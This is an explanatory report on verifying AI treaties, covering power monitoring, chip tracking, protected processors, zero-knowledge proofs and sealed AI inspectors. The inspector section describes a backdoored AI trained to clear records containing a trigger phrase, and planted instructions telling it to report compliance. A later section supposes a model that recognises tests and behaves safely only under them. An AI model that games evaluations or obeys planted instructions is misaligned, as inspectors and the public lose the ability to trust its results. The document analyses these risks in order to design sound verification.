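Power draw is more useful for recognising the kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the pattern of the permitted work (inference and idling) and flagged everything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second recordings that contained training, some of it disguised. In a continuous test it caught all 188 secret episodes, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

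These are very good results for one chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine the readings of many chips before acting. The test also used a tiny model, with 168 million weights, and did not include a host that adjusted its disguise to this detector.

The method also shares a weakness with warhead templates, because a flawed reference makes its results unreliable. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference recordings, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all idle time, which inspectors would notice. But if the host had secretly trained a model during the reference recording, the monitor could later miss training. Inspectors would have to control the reference recording about as carefully as they would guard a reference warhead.

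### Missing chips

All these methods start from a list of chips, so a secret data centre full of unlisted ones would defeat them. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. If each matched an H100 and all worked together at full speed, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days. They are probably scattered and of different types, but a register started today would still be missing a very large number of chips.

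Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden buildings, because few factories make the chips and training can be spread over many small sites. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by timing its replies, which take longer to arrive from farther away. This requires each chip to have a secret key that its owner cannot extract. Such checks would help with future chips but would do little to find those that have already disappeared, so much of that search would fall to national intelligence.

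### How close the designs are to use

Researchers have tested some of the parts. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a prototype that checks fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The host seals its records, and the checker reruns selected steps. In tests on a model with about 1.5 billion weights, the prototype rejected records with false results, skipped steps or swapped data. Checking each of five very small test units took about two to three seconds of processor time, not counting the training or the network. The paper notes that these tests do not prove the method is secure.

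Cankaya and colleagues had simulated parts of their gateway in software but had not yet built the device. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Other engineers have built traffic filters that run at full speed, so speed is probably not a fundamental obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The low-trust draft sets a target of keeping the whole system below 10 per cent of the cost of the chips it monitors, and ideally below 1 per cent, but nobody has measured the actual cost.

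Estimates of readiness vary by component. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computation in data centres but could do so after five years of serious effort. They thought the network devices might take only several months to design, build and install. Scher and Thiergart expected most of the methods they studied to need years of research. Baker and colleagues think hosts could probably get around both the chip features and the outside devices until researchers solve many remaining problems. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity.

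The sealed cluster is among the least developed parts. Harack and colleagues still list a plan for building one as future work, and the low-trust draft doesn't settle how the two sides would install its computers or supply its electricity safely. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and counting could start much sooner. Scher and Thiergart point out that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. A state that wants an agreement soon would therefore have to accept more intrusive inspections than these designs are meant to require.

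## Confirming what an AI model is and does without exposing its weights

Some rules would apply to what a model does, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. For example, a treaty might forbid companies from releasing any model that gives real help with making a biological weapon. To enforce this, an inspector would have to confirm that the host has presented the model it declared, that this model passed an agreed test, and that the public is now using the model that passed.

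Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A host could present a harmless model in place of the declared one, and it would genuinely pass the test. Or the host could test the right model and deploy a different version the next day.

Hashes can connect the claims. If the host commits to a hash of the model's weights when training ends, the inspector can check for the same hash at the test and again while the model is in use. Snapshots from the chips, like those Shavit proposed, could link that hash to a declared training run. The commitment must also cover the software around the model, including any standing instructions the company adds to each conversation, because these affect the model's behaviour too. Inspectors can't use hashes to detect a second model that the host never declared.

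### Secrets on both sides

When an inspector tests an AI model, both sides have secrets to protect, unlike at Votkinsk, where the X-ray image put only Soviet secrets at risk. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. A host that sees the questions can also train its model to pass the test without making the model safer.

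Companies generally give outside evaluators what Harack calls "black box" access. They can send questions and read the answers, but cannot examine the weights, algorithms or training data. This protects the weights fairly well, but it exposes the evaluators' questions, which go to the company's own computers, and gives the evaluators no proof of which model replied.

The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a more balanced arrangement. They ran code on private data from more than one participant. All the participants could inspect the code beforehand, and each kept its data hidden from the others. Harack thinks companies and oversight bodies could use this approach at scale today.

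### Protected processors

These demonstrations depend on special hardware. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor, designed to keep data hidden even from the machine's owner. *Attestation* is a signed statement by the hardware about which software it is running. The processor signs with a secret key that nobody should be able to extract, and anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

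*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete test of this kind. A protected machine starts from software that anyone can examine and creates a pair of keys, one public and one secret. It attests to the software and the public key together. After the host and the inspector have both checked the attestation, the host sends the weights and the inspector sends the questions and the program that marks the answers, all encrypted with the public key. Only the protected machine can decrypt them.

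The machine hashes the model and the test, runs the test in an isolated compartment and releases a single overall score. An attestation in a public log ties the score to both hashes. To show that it is using the same model, the company serves it from a protected machine, which stops if the model's hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation linking it to the model, the question and the test score.

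The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on Amazon's protected machines. It processed 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. Most of this 48-fold difference came from using ordinary processors, while the protection about doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that protected graphics chips could reduce the cost to about five times the normal level.

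Limited memory also forced them to compress the weights. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the questions on a general-knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model, though their settings also differed slightly. The protected machine can attest that one model is a compressed copy of another, but an inspector who tested only the copy still could not assume that the original behaves the same way.

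Both sides have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several manufacturers' machines, so that each party can later rely on the attestation it trusts. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because every machine holds the secrets. Suppose each of three machines has an independent 5 per cent chance of being flawed. The chance that all three are flawed is 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is flawed and might leak is about 14 per cent.

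Recent physical attacks on protected processors matter most when the host owns the machine. A cloud customer worries mainly about intruders and dishonest staff, but an inspected state can open the case, attach probes and spend months on the attack. If it extracted the signing key, it could forge attestations for tests that never took place. Moving the machine to the inspector's premises would put the weights at risk instead. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's declared protection for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks. Harack considers the technology probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

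### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust a chip. The host runs the model on its own computers and sends the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The inspector checks the proof without seeing the weights.

Many of these proofs turn the steps of a computation into algebraic curves. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so someone who compares them at a point picked at random from a million has at most a one-in-a-million chance of mistaking one for the other. Real proofs use far more complicated curves, but the principle is the same. A single false step changes the curve, and a few random checks will almost certainly expose the change. Additional random numbers hide the weights.

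*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to testing a model. The inspector first chooses how to measure performance and what range of results is acceptable. The host then commits to its weights before the inspector chooses the questions, so the host cannot train the model to fit them. Finally, the host runs the model on the questions and proves the result.

A proof of this kind protects the host's secrets but not the inspector's, because the host sees the questions. The host can use them to prepare its next model, so the inspector needs new questions each time. Any dangerous knowledge in the questions also reaches the host.

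Such proofs used to be too slow for large models. *DiFR* (November 2025) cited a method that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described the best proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model.

In November 2026 Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, which is much faster. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Committing to the weights takes the host 39 minutes, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. Proving takes roughly 72 times as much computing as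 running the model, or 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

The table compares this with two other results from autumn 2026. The first comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which used ordinary processors.

| Source | Model | Text covered | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, under 1 billion weights | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | 512 tokens | 131 seconds |
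| Pogorelec, on FlashProve | 400 billion weights, 17 billion active | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds |

The hardware differs, and Liang and colleagues timed each operation separately on made-up numbers and added up the times instead of producing one full proof. Their method also proves facts about a copy of the model whose weights have been rounded to whole numbers, so an inspector would have to know that this copy is the one in use.

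At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about 2.6 hours. The proofs would fill about 19 gigabytes, and checking them would take nearly five hours on a 24-core computer. Proving answers this way is affordable for a test, but not for every answer the public receives. A company could instead commit to all its answers and prove a random one in 1,000, which would add about 7 per cent to its computing bill. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as one possible use of such proofs.

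The remaining doubts about FlashProve concern the software more than the mathematics. Its developers used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove the protocol's main properties, including that it reveals nothing beyond the claim being proved. But they do not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running program match exactly. Someone has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they match the paper's claims, and the program that produces the proofs still needs an ordinary review.

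Much faster checks exist if the host will accept leaking some of the model's weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tests a method that commits to a whole computation and then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through it. On a model with 7 billion weights, this took milliseconds, while zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system, took 388 seconds. But each proof is about 3.4 megabytes and includes some of the weights. If half of each proof is weights and no two proofs overlap, fewer than 10,000 proofs would reveal all of a 14-gigabyte model.

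### Computing on divided secrets

*Secure multi-party computation* lets two or more parties calculate a result from their combined secrets without showing those secrets to one another. Each party splits its numbers into random-looking pieces and hands some of them over.

Suppose the host's secret is 37 and the inspector's is 5, and both count on a clock that returns to 0 after 99. The host splits 37 into 81 and 56, which add up to 137, or 37 on the clock. It keeps 81 and gives the inspector 56. The inspector splits 5 into 68 and 37, gives the host 68 and keeps the other piece. The host adds 81 and 68 and gets 49, and the inspector adds 56 and 37 and gets 93. These results add up to 142, or 42 on the clock, which is the sum of the two secrets. Neither of the exchanged pieces reveals anything about the secret it came from.

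Multiplication is harder because each side's pieces have to combine with the other's, so the two computers must exchange additional masked numbers. A model with 7 billion weights does roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token, and the traffic is very heavy even when the computers bundle these exchanges. The method is better suited to short calculations, such as comparing a secret score with a secret threshold.

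In principle, this protects both the weights and the questions without a trusted manufacturer or a guarded building. Versions that detect cheating need more computation than those that assume both sides follow the procedure. The host could also feed in the wrong model, so the calculation must check the model against the host's commitment.

### A computer under joint control

The sealed cluster that researchers propose for rechecking training runs could also test models. The host would supply the weights and the inspector the questions, and both sides would guard the machine. Testing needs much less computing power than rechecking training. In the comparison with FlashProve, eight H100s were enough to run the 400-billion-weight model at normal speed, so a few servers in a locked room might be enough.

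Here the two sides rely on their own guards and on having built the room together, which makes sense for rival states that would not trust a chip company. Harack adds that a human inspector remembers what he has seen, whereas both sides can check code line by line to confirm that it keeps nothing. The main costs, which nobody has yet measured, would be construction and guarding.

### An AI inspector

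A fixed test needs a question whose answer a program can check. Some questions are hard to put in that form, such as whether a company's records show that it deliberately trained a model to attack power grids. A human expert could read the records and judge, but would then learn the company's methods.

An AI model could read the secret material instead. The two sides would agree on a model and load it into a sealed computer with the material. The model would choose one answer from a short list, such as "violation", "no violation" or "unclear", and the two sides would then erase that copy of the model and everything it had read. Scher and Thiergart think that an AI system both sides trust could check complicated properties without revealing anything else, but only if AI technology develops favourably.

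Limiting the AI to four possible answers means the inspector learns at most two bits from each inspection, provided that the answer always arrives after the same delay. But a host accused of a violation would find the verdict hard to dispute without knowing which file the AI might have misread. One solution is to give a written explanation to the host alone, since the records are its own, though the explanation might reveal what the inspector was looking for.

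Agreeing on the model would be much harder. Whoever trained it could have taught it to clear any records that contain a certain phrase. This is the same problem as the "hidden switch" in the warhead devices, but in a system far too large for anyone to read. The host could also plant instructions in its own files that tell the AI to report compliance. Testing the AI on sample records with known violations would not expose a trigger that only one side knew. If each side supplied its own AI and every finding required both to agree, a rigged AI could no longer clear the host alone, but it could still block every finding.

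### One thousand hidden questions

Suppose a treaty allows a model to be released only if it gives dangerous help on at most 2 per cent of a set of questions about pathogens. The inspector writes 1,000 questions and a marking program. The host commits to its model and the inspector commits to the questions. A computer that both sides control then shows "pass" if 20 or fewer answers are dangerous, and "fail" otherwise.

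If the model passes, the inspector learns that it gave between 0 and 20 dangerous answers, but not the exact number or which questions led to them. The host learns the same result without seeing the questions, and the inspector never sees the weights.

A model that gives dangerous help in response to 1 per cent of such questions has less than a 0.2 per cent chance of failing through bad luck. A model that does so for 3 per cent has about a 3 per cent chance of passing. But if the host could resubmit the second model 20 times, with new questions each time, it would have about an even chance of passing at least once. The two sides therefore have to limit the number of attempts. They also have to fix the threshold in advance, as with the mass threshold in a warhead device.

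The host runs a further risk because it cannot read the questions. All 1,000 might be about one secret military project, and the marking program might show "pass" only if the model knows about it. The inspector could not steal the model with that single bit, but could use it to confirm a suspicion. Someone other than the inspector therefore has to check that the questions are about pathogens. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, a regulator agrees on the test with the evaluator beforehand.

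The result can also be accurate but misleading if the model behaves differently under test. Imagine a model that gives dangerous help 30 per cent of the time in ordinary use, but recognises 95 per cent of the test questions as a test and refuses to answer them. On a test of 1,000 questions, it would give 15 dangerous answers on average, and if the limit were 20, it would pass about nine times in ten. The attestation or proof would still be genuine, because the declared model did give those answers. A longer test with a proportionate limit would make the model more likely to pass. With 10,000 questions and a limit of 200, it would be almost certain to do so.

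Hiding the questions stops the host from training the model on them, but the model could still recognise that it is being tested. It might be better to assess real conversations. If the company has committed to every answer it serves, the inspector can pick some at random and have the sealed computer count the dangerous ones. This would require putting users' private messages into the computer, and a model that misbehaved only in rare circumstances might still escape detection. Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties may remain impossible to verify even if engineers solve the security problems, because the science of testing models is at an early stage.

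### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2026 METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, used the more traditional method of sending people to examine Anthropic's secrets. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October estimating how much faster the company was improving its models. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that progress was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

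METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and that METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it. Anthropic did not redact the main conclusions, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

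Anthropic's concern is plausible, since its competitors would read the report. But a company that chooses what to remove after seeing the evidence can also remove anything that embarrasses it.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had a public and a private version. The public version said that Anthropic's research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

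Redaction sometimes removes less. Earlier in the year, METR studied the risk of AI agents escaping control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

A filter that both sides had agreed on beforehand would have kept Anthropic from deciding what to hide once it knew the results, but it might not have told the public more. Suppose they had agreed that a sealed computer would report only whether the speed-up had reached 2. METR's main estimate from test scores was 1.9, and other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The computer would have answered "no", leaving much the same impression as the public version of the August report. METR's staff, unlike the computer, could weigh conflicting evidence and explain how uncertain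 they were.

They could do so because they had seen the secrets, and they took that knowledge home, as UNSCOM's experts did. Anthropic could accept this from an American nonprofit, but the United States and China are unlikely to let each other's experts spend eleven weeks inside their leading laboratories. A filter may be the only option rivals would accept for questions that a computer can settle.

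Where verification depends on human judgment, the parties could at least agree in advance which figures the inspectors will publish and what kinds of detail the host may remove. Chemical weapons inspectors already work in a similar way, and their power to record an "uncertainty" discourages companies from hiding too much.

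## What AI monitoring would still tell an enemy

Even if every filter worked and no inspector ever obtained a model weight, a line of code or a customer's message, monitoring would still reveal where the host's computing power is, what keeps it running and when the host uses it. When Baker and colleagues write about confidentiality, they mainly mean protecting models, data and code from theft. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a firm that builds monitoring hardware, also proposes withholding "unrelated infrastructure details". But inspectors who have to account for every chip need to know a good deal about the infrastructure.

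### Buildings, power and timing

Large data centres and their power sources are visible from outside, as Daley notes, so a list of sites might not tell a well-equipped enemy much about where they are. Chip counts would show which sites matter. If three of a country's twelve sites held 80 per cent of its chips, an attacker with few missiles would know where to aim them. The total would also show the most computing the country could do in a war, for example in cyber operations or intelligence analysis. Scher and Thiergart suggest that chips able to prove their location remotely might reveal only the general area. That would help keep smaller sites off a target list, but inspectors could not then visit to count the chips.

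Electricity readings show how much power a site uses, and installing the meters could show inspectors which lines supply it. This information could help a saboteur, who might find a substation easier to reach than a guarded hall full of chips.

Records of outages would show which sites break down often and how long repairs take. After an attack, they would also show the attacker whether it had worked. Iran might fear inspections of its bombed nuclear sites partly for the same reason. Yet inspectors need these records, because otherwise a host could call any refusal a breakdown. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for a commercial AI service that proves its answers in zero knowledge, has a similar problem. It lists what the service would still disclose, including the dates of model updates and a public log of outages. The service deliberately does not disclose a running count of requests. If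 a customer's requests at noon and one o'clock were numbered 5,000,000 and 5,200,000, the customer would know how busy the whole service had been.

A rival that knows when a large training run began and how long it will last can estimate when the new model will be ready. If the rival expects the model to give its developer a decisive lead, it has a reason to sabotage the run before it finishes. Daley therefore thinks exchanging warnings of large runs makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. Otherwise the leader would be giving away its advantage.

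The share of capacity that the armed forces use may be the most sensitive figure. A sudden rise could signal preparations for an operation, and a share near the maximum would show that the country had little in reserve. Even the American government has reason to worry about shortages. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. One apparent reason was concern that the company lacked the compute to serve both them and the government.

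### What 4,380 bits can reveal

If twelve data centres each sent the inspector one yes-or-no answer a day, together they would release at most 12 × 365 = 4,380 bits a year, enough for about 550 characters of text. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, so copying it through this channel would take about 1.8 billion years.

Suppose the daily question is whether a large training run is under way. The answer is "no" at all twelve sites until 3 March, when it changes to "yes" at three of them for 90 days. An enemy learns the day the run began and can guess that the three sites are working together. If the chip register shows 100,000 H100s at each site, the enemy can also calculate that the run used at most 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the answer at one site returns to "no" for two days in April, that site has probably had a breakdown.

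An inspector who could choose the questions would need even fewer answers. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that reads hidden records and gives the inspecting organisation only true-or-false answers. Twelve sites and 365 days make 4,380 combinations, and 13 such answers can distinguish 8,192 (2¹³) possibilities, so 13 well-chosen questions would be enough to find the site and day on which a run began.

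Less reliable answers would leak less, but they would also make the check worse. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) calculates the minimum leak for a check that distinguishes human writing from machine-made text. If the two are equally likely, a check that accepts all human writing and 1 per cent of machine-made texts must reveal at least 0.95 of a bit about the source. If it accepts 20 per cent of machine-made texts, the minimum falls to 0.53 of a bit. The same arithmetic applies to other yes-or-no checks.

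A more useful approach is for the sites to report only whether their work has stayed within the rules. An honest host's answer is then "yes" every day, and a year of answers reveals nothing about its schedule. The Princeton warhead measurement uses the same principle, since every genuine warhead should produce the same blank image. The approach doesn't help in Daley's test case, where the host must declare large runs in advance, because the inspector is supposed to learn when a run starts.

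### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that fear of such inferences can make an agreement harder and harder to reach. The host restricts the data it provides because it fears what an enemy could infer from them. With less data, the inspector is less sure that the host is complying. Opponents of the agreement at home use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the host more afraid of espionage. AI can speed up this cycle, because software that is better at finding a secret training run is also better at finding other secrets in the same data.

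The first part of the argument is well supported. Khrushchev refused inspectors partly because of what they might learn about his missiles, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report that could have helped competitors. A host must also consider what future software could extract from data it hands over today. The low-trust design's records, for instance, can link each pass of data through a model to the hardware and time that processed it. The inspector normally receives only hashes of these records, but anyone who obtained the originals would have a detailed log of the site's activity.

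There is some evidence that AI can find secrets in data that look harmless. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), AI models that correctly refused to reveal a secret still left traces of it in their routine answers. An adversary trained to find such traces recovered full US Social Security numbers from AI agents running on two leading models. But those agents had the secret in their context as they wrote. A power log is a much simpler record, and nobody can use it to infer anything that didn't affect the power.

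Restricting an inspector's data often leaves more doubt, but not when the hidden data have no bearing on compliance. Kimpson and colleagues found that an inspector with only a power meter can rule out far less hidden work than one who can also recompute the declared work and impose further restrictions. But hiding the image of a warhead's interior does not stop an inspector from comparing two warheads.

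Doubt raises the standard of proof only if people with the power to block an agreement want to raise it. Opponents of a nuclear test ban exploited doubts about muffled explosions, yet Western governments repeatedly lowered the number of inspections they demanded.

A higher standard of verification doesn't always require more access. Inspectors can improve their chance of finding a false record by making more random checks, and if the records are genuine, each extra check reveals only that another record passed. Better satellites or a more complete chip register could also help.

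Changes in AI may create more pressure for inspectors' access than doubt does. A more efficient training method can produce a dangerous model with less compute than the limit allows, and Daley points out that some models gain new abilities from longer reasoning, without a new training run. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a durable halt to AI development would have to cover algorithms and data as well as compute. Inspectors would then have to examine the research itself, which contains the secrets.

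### Filters that the host can audit

Daley's main remedy, which he calls *filterability*, is that the host should be able to verify what the monitoring equipment collected, what the inspector kept and what anyone disclosed. The technical body running the system would state in advance what each device could reveal beyond compliance, test how much information leaked when inspectors repeated questions or combined the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone could store the results.

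The Soviets had a simple check of this kind at Votkinsk, where radiation detectors on the railcar showed them where the X-ray beam had gone. Iraq had nothing comparable for the cameras UNSCOM installed. In the low-trust design for data centres, an optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything the inspector receives. The host can then know exactly which bits have left, but it can't know what an enemy will combine them with. Daley accepts that no such safeguard can limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

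Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that showed how to measure and reduce leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He does not think it proves that filters would work across a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state. Leaks can also build up over many answers, even if each is accurate and harmless. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) reaches this conclusion about exchanges in which an AI system defends an answer under cross-examination, and recommends measuring the total disclosure, including what people can learn when an exchange breaks off. Shorter exchanges or less precise answers might help, but the effect of each on accuracy would need its own study.

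Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that no filter of this kind can make certain checks private if they depend on an outside judgement or measurement. Suppose a company claims to have a secret molecule that passes every laboratory test. A dishonest company could pick a molecule at random and make up the results. To catch it, the customer must have the real laboratory test that molecule, which requires knowing what it is. A check that can catch a dishonest company would therefore also reveal an honest company's molecule.

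The proof treats the test results as random, so it rules out a private method that works for every such check, but private methods may still exist for particular checks. Chiesa and colleagues also show that the problem disappears if the laboratory signs its results, because the customer can then rely on the signature. But both sides have to trust the laboratory, which still sees the molecule. In AI monitoring, the laboratory's role might fall to a power meter that signs its readings or to experts who judge whether a model's answers are dangerous. Rival states would have to agree on who builds the meter or chooses the experts.

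Daley wants both sides to start testing filters before their negotiating positions harden, with agreed assumptions about the attacker, disclosed funding and independent replication. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on similar work for the nuclear test ban, a pace he thinks is too slow for AI. Some testing has begun. Amodo describes a trial by a startup, Lucid Computing, in which a government-funded team attacks monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

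### Hiding military work and delaying reports

If the armed forces had their own data centres, inspectors at civilian sites would learn much less about military computing. Moving the work would be expensive, and the new buildings would be obvious targets. The move would make violations only slightly harder to detect if inspectors could still count the military chips and check that no cables linked them to civilian ones, but much harder if the military sites were closed to inspection.

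A full exemption would give the host a place to hide a banned run. To keep exempt chips from performing 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, the agreement could exempt only about 3,200 H100s in the whole country, a limit that a major military power would probably reject. Dividing exempt chips among small sites would not solve the problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could combine for a large run. Strict limits on the connections between sites might allow a larger exemption, but enforcing them would require inspecting the cables.

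Delaying reports protects information that goes out of date, such as the timing of a run, but does little to protect the location of a building. A 30-day delay would also let a host with 100,000 H100s finish a banned run and copy the model before the inspector heard of it. Daley observes that detection at that point "provides information, not a warning".

Combining the figures from many sites would hide what each one was doing, but it could also hide a violation. A country with a million H100s could do about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 30 days. If it reported its total use only to the nearest 5 per cent, each 5 per cent step would represent 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rounding could hide a banned run.

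Article IX of the draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. Their reports to the treaty's council would keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. This would keep some secrets from the governments on the council, but the auditors would still see them.

A better compromise might be to send an alarm about a violation at once and delay everything else. A sealed computer at the host's site would need current data to do this, but an honest host would set off the alarm only by accident. How much the delay weakened detection would depend mainly on how reliable the alarm was.

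Two rivals usually agree to expose themselves equally to each other. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the parties themselves did the checking in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in two-party treaties. Reciprocity does not weaken detection, and it gives each side a reason to restrain its inspectors. But equal access can harm one side more than the other. A state with most of its chips at three sites has more to fear from exchanging site lists than a state with chips at fifty. If the more exposed state got extra protection in return, such as fewer visits, violations there would be harder to detect.

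### What governments have said

On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to Amodo. The request did not commit the American or Chinese government to anything. The AI verification system that President Trump offered at the UN in 2025 concerned biological weapons, not limits on AI.

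Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that American and Chinese lawmakers seemed to be retreating from ambitious domestic AI regulation because each government feared falling behind the other. The American politicians they quote worried about "ceding ground to China", and the Chinese discussion they cite described failure to develop as the greatest threat to security. These objections were about competition, not espionage.

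That is weak evidence about how either government would respond to a request for inspections. Politicians debating domestic rules have little reason to mention foreign spies. The United States backed away from "anytime, anywhere" inspections only when the Soviet Union seemed likely to accept them. Either government might likewise begin to object for fear of espionage once it had to decide which of its own data centres to open to inspectors.
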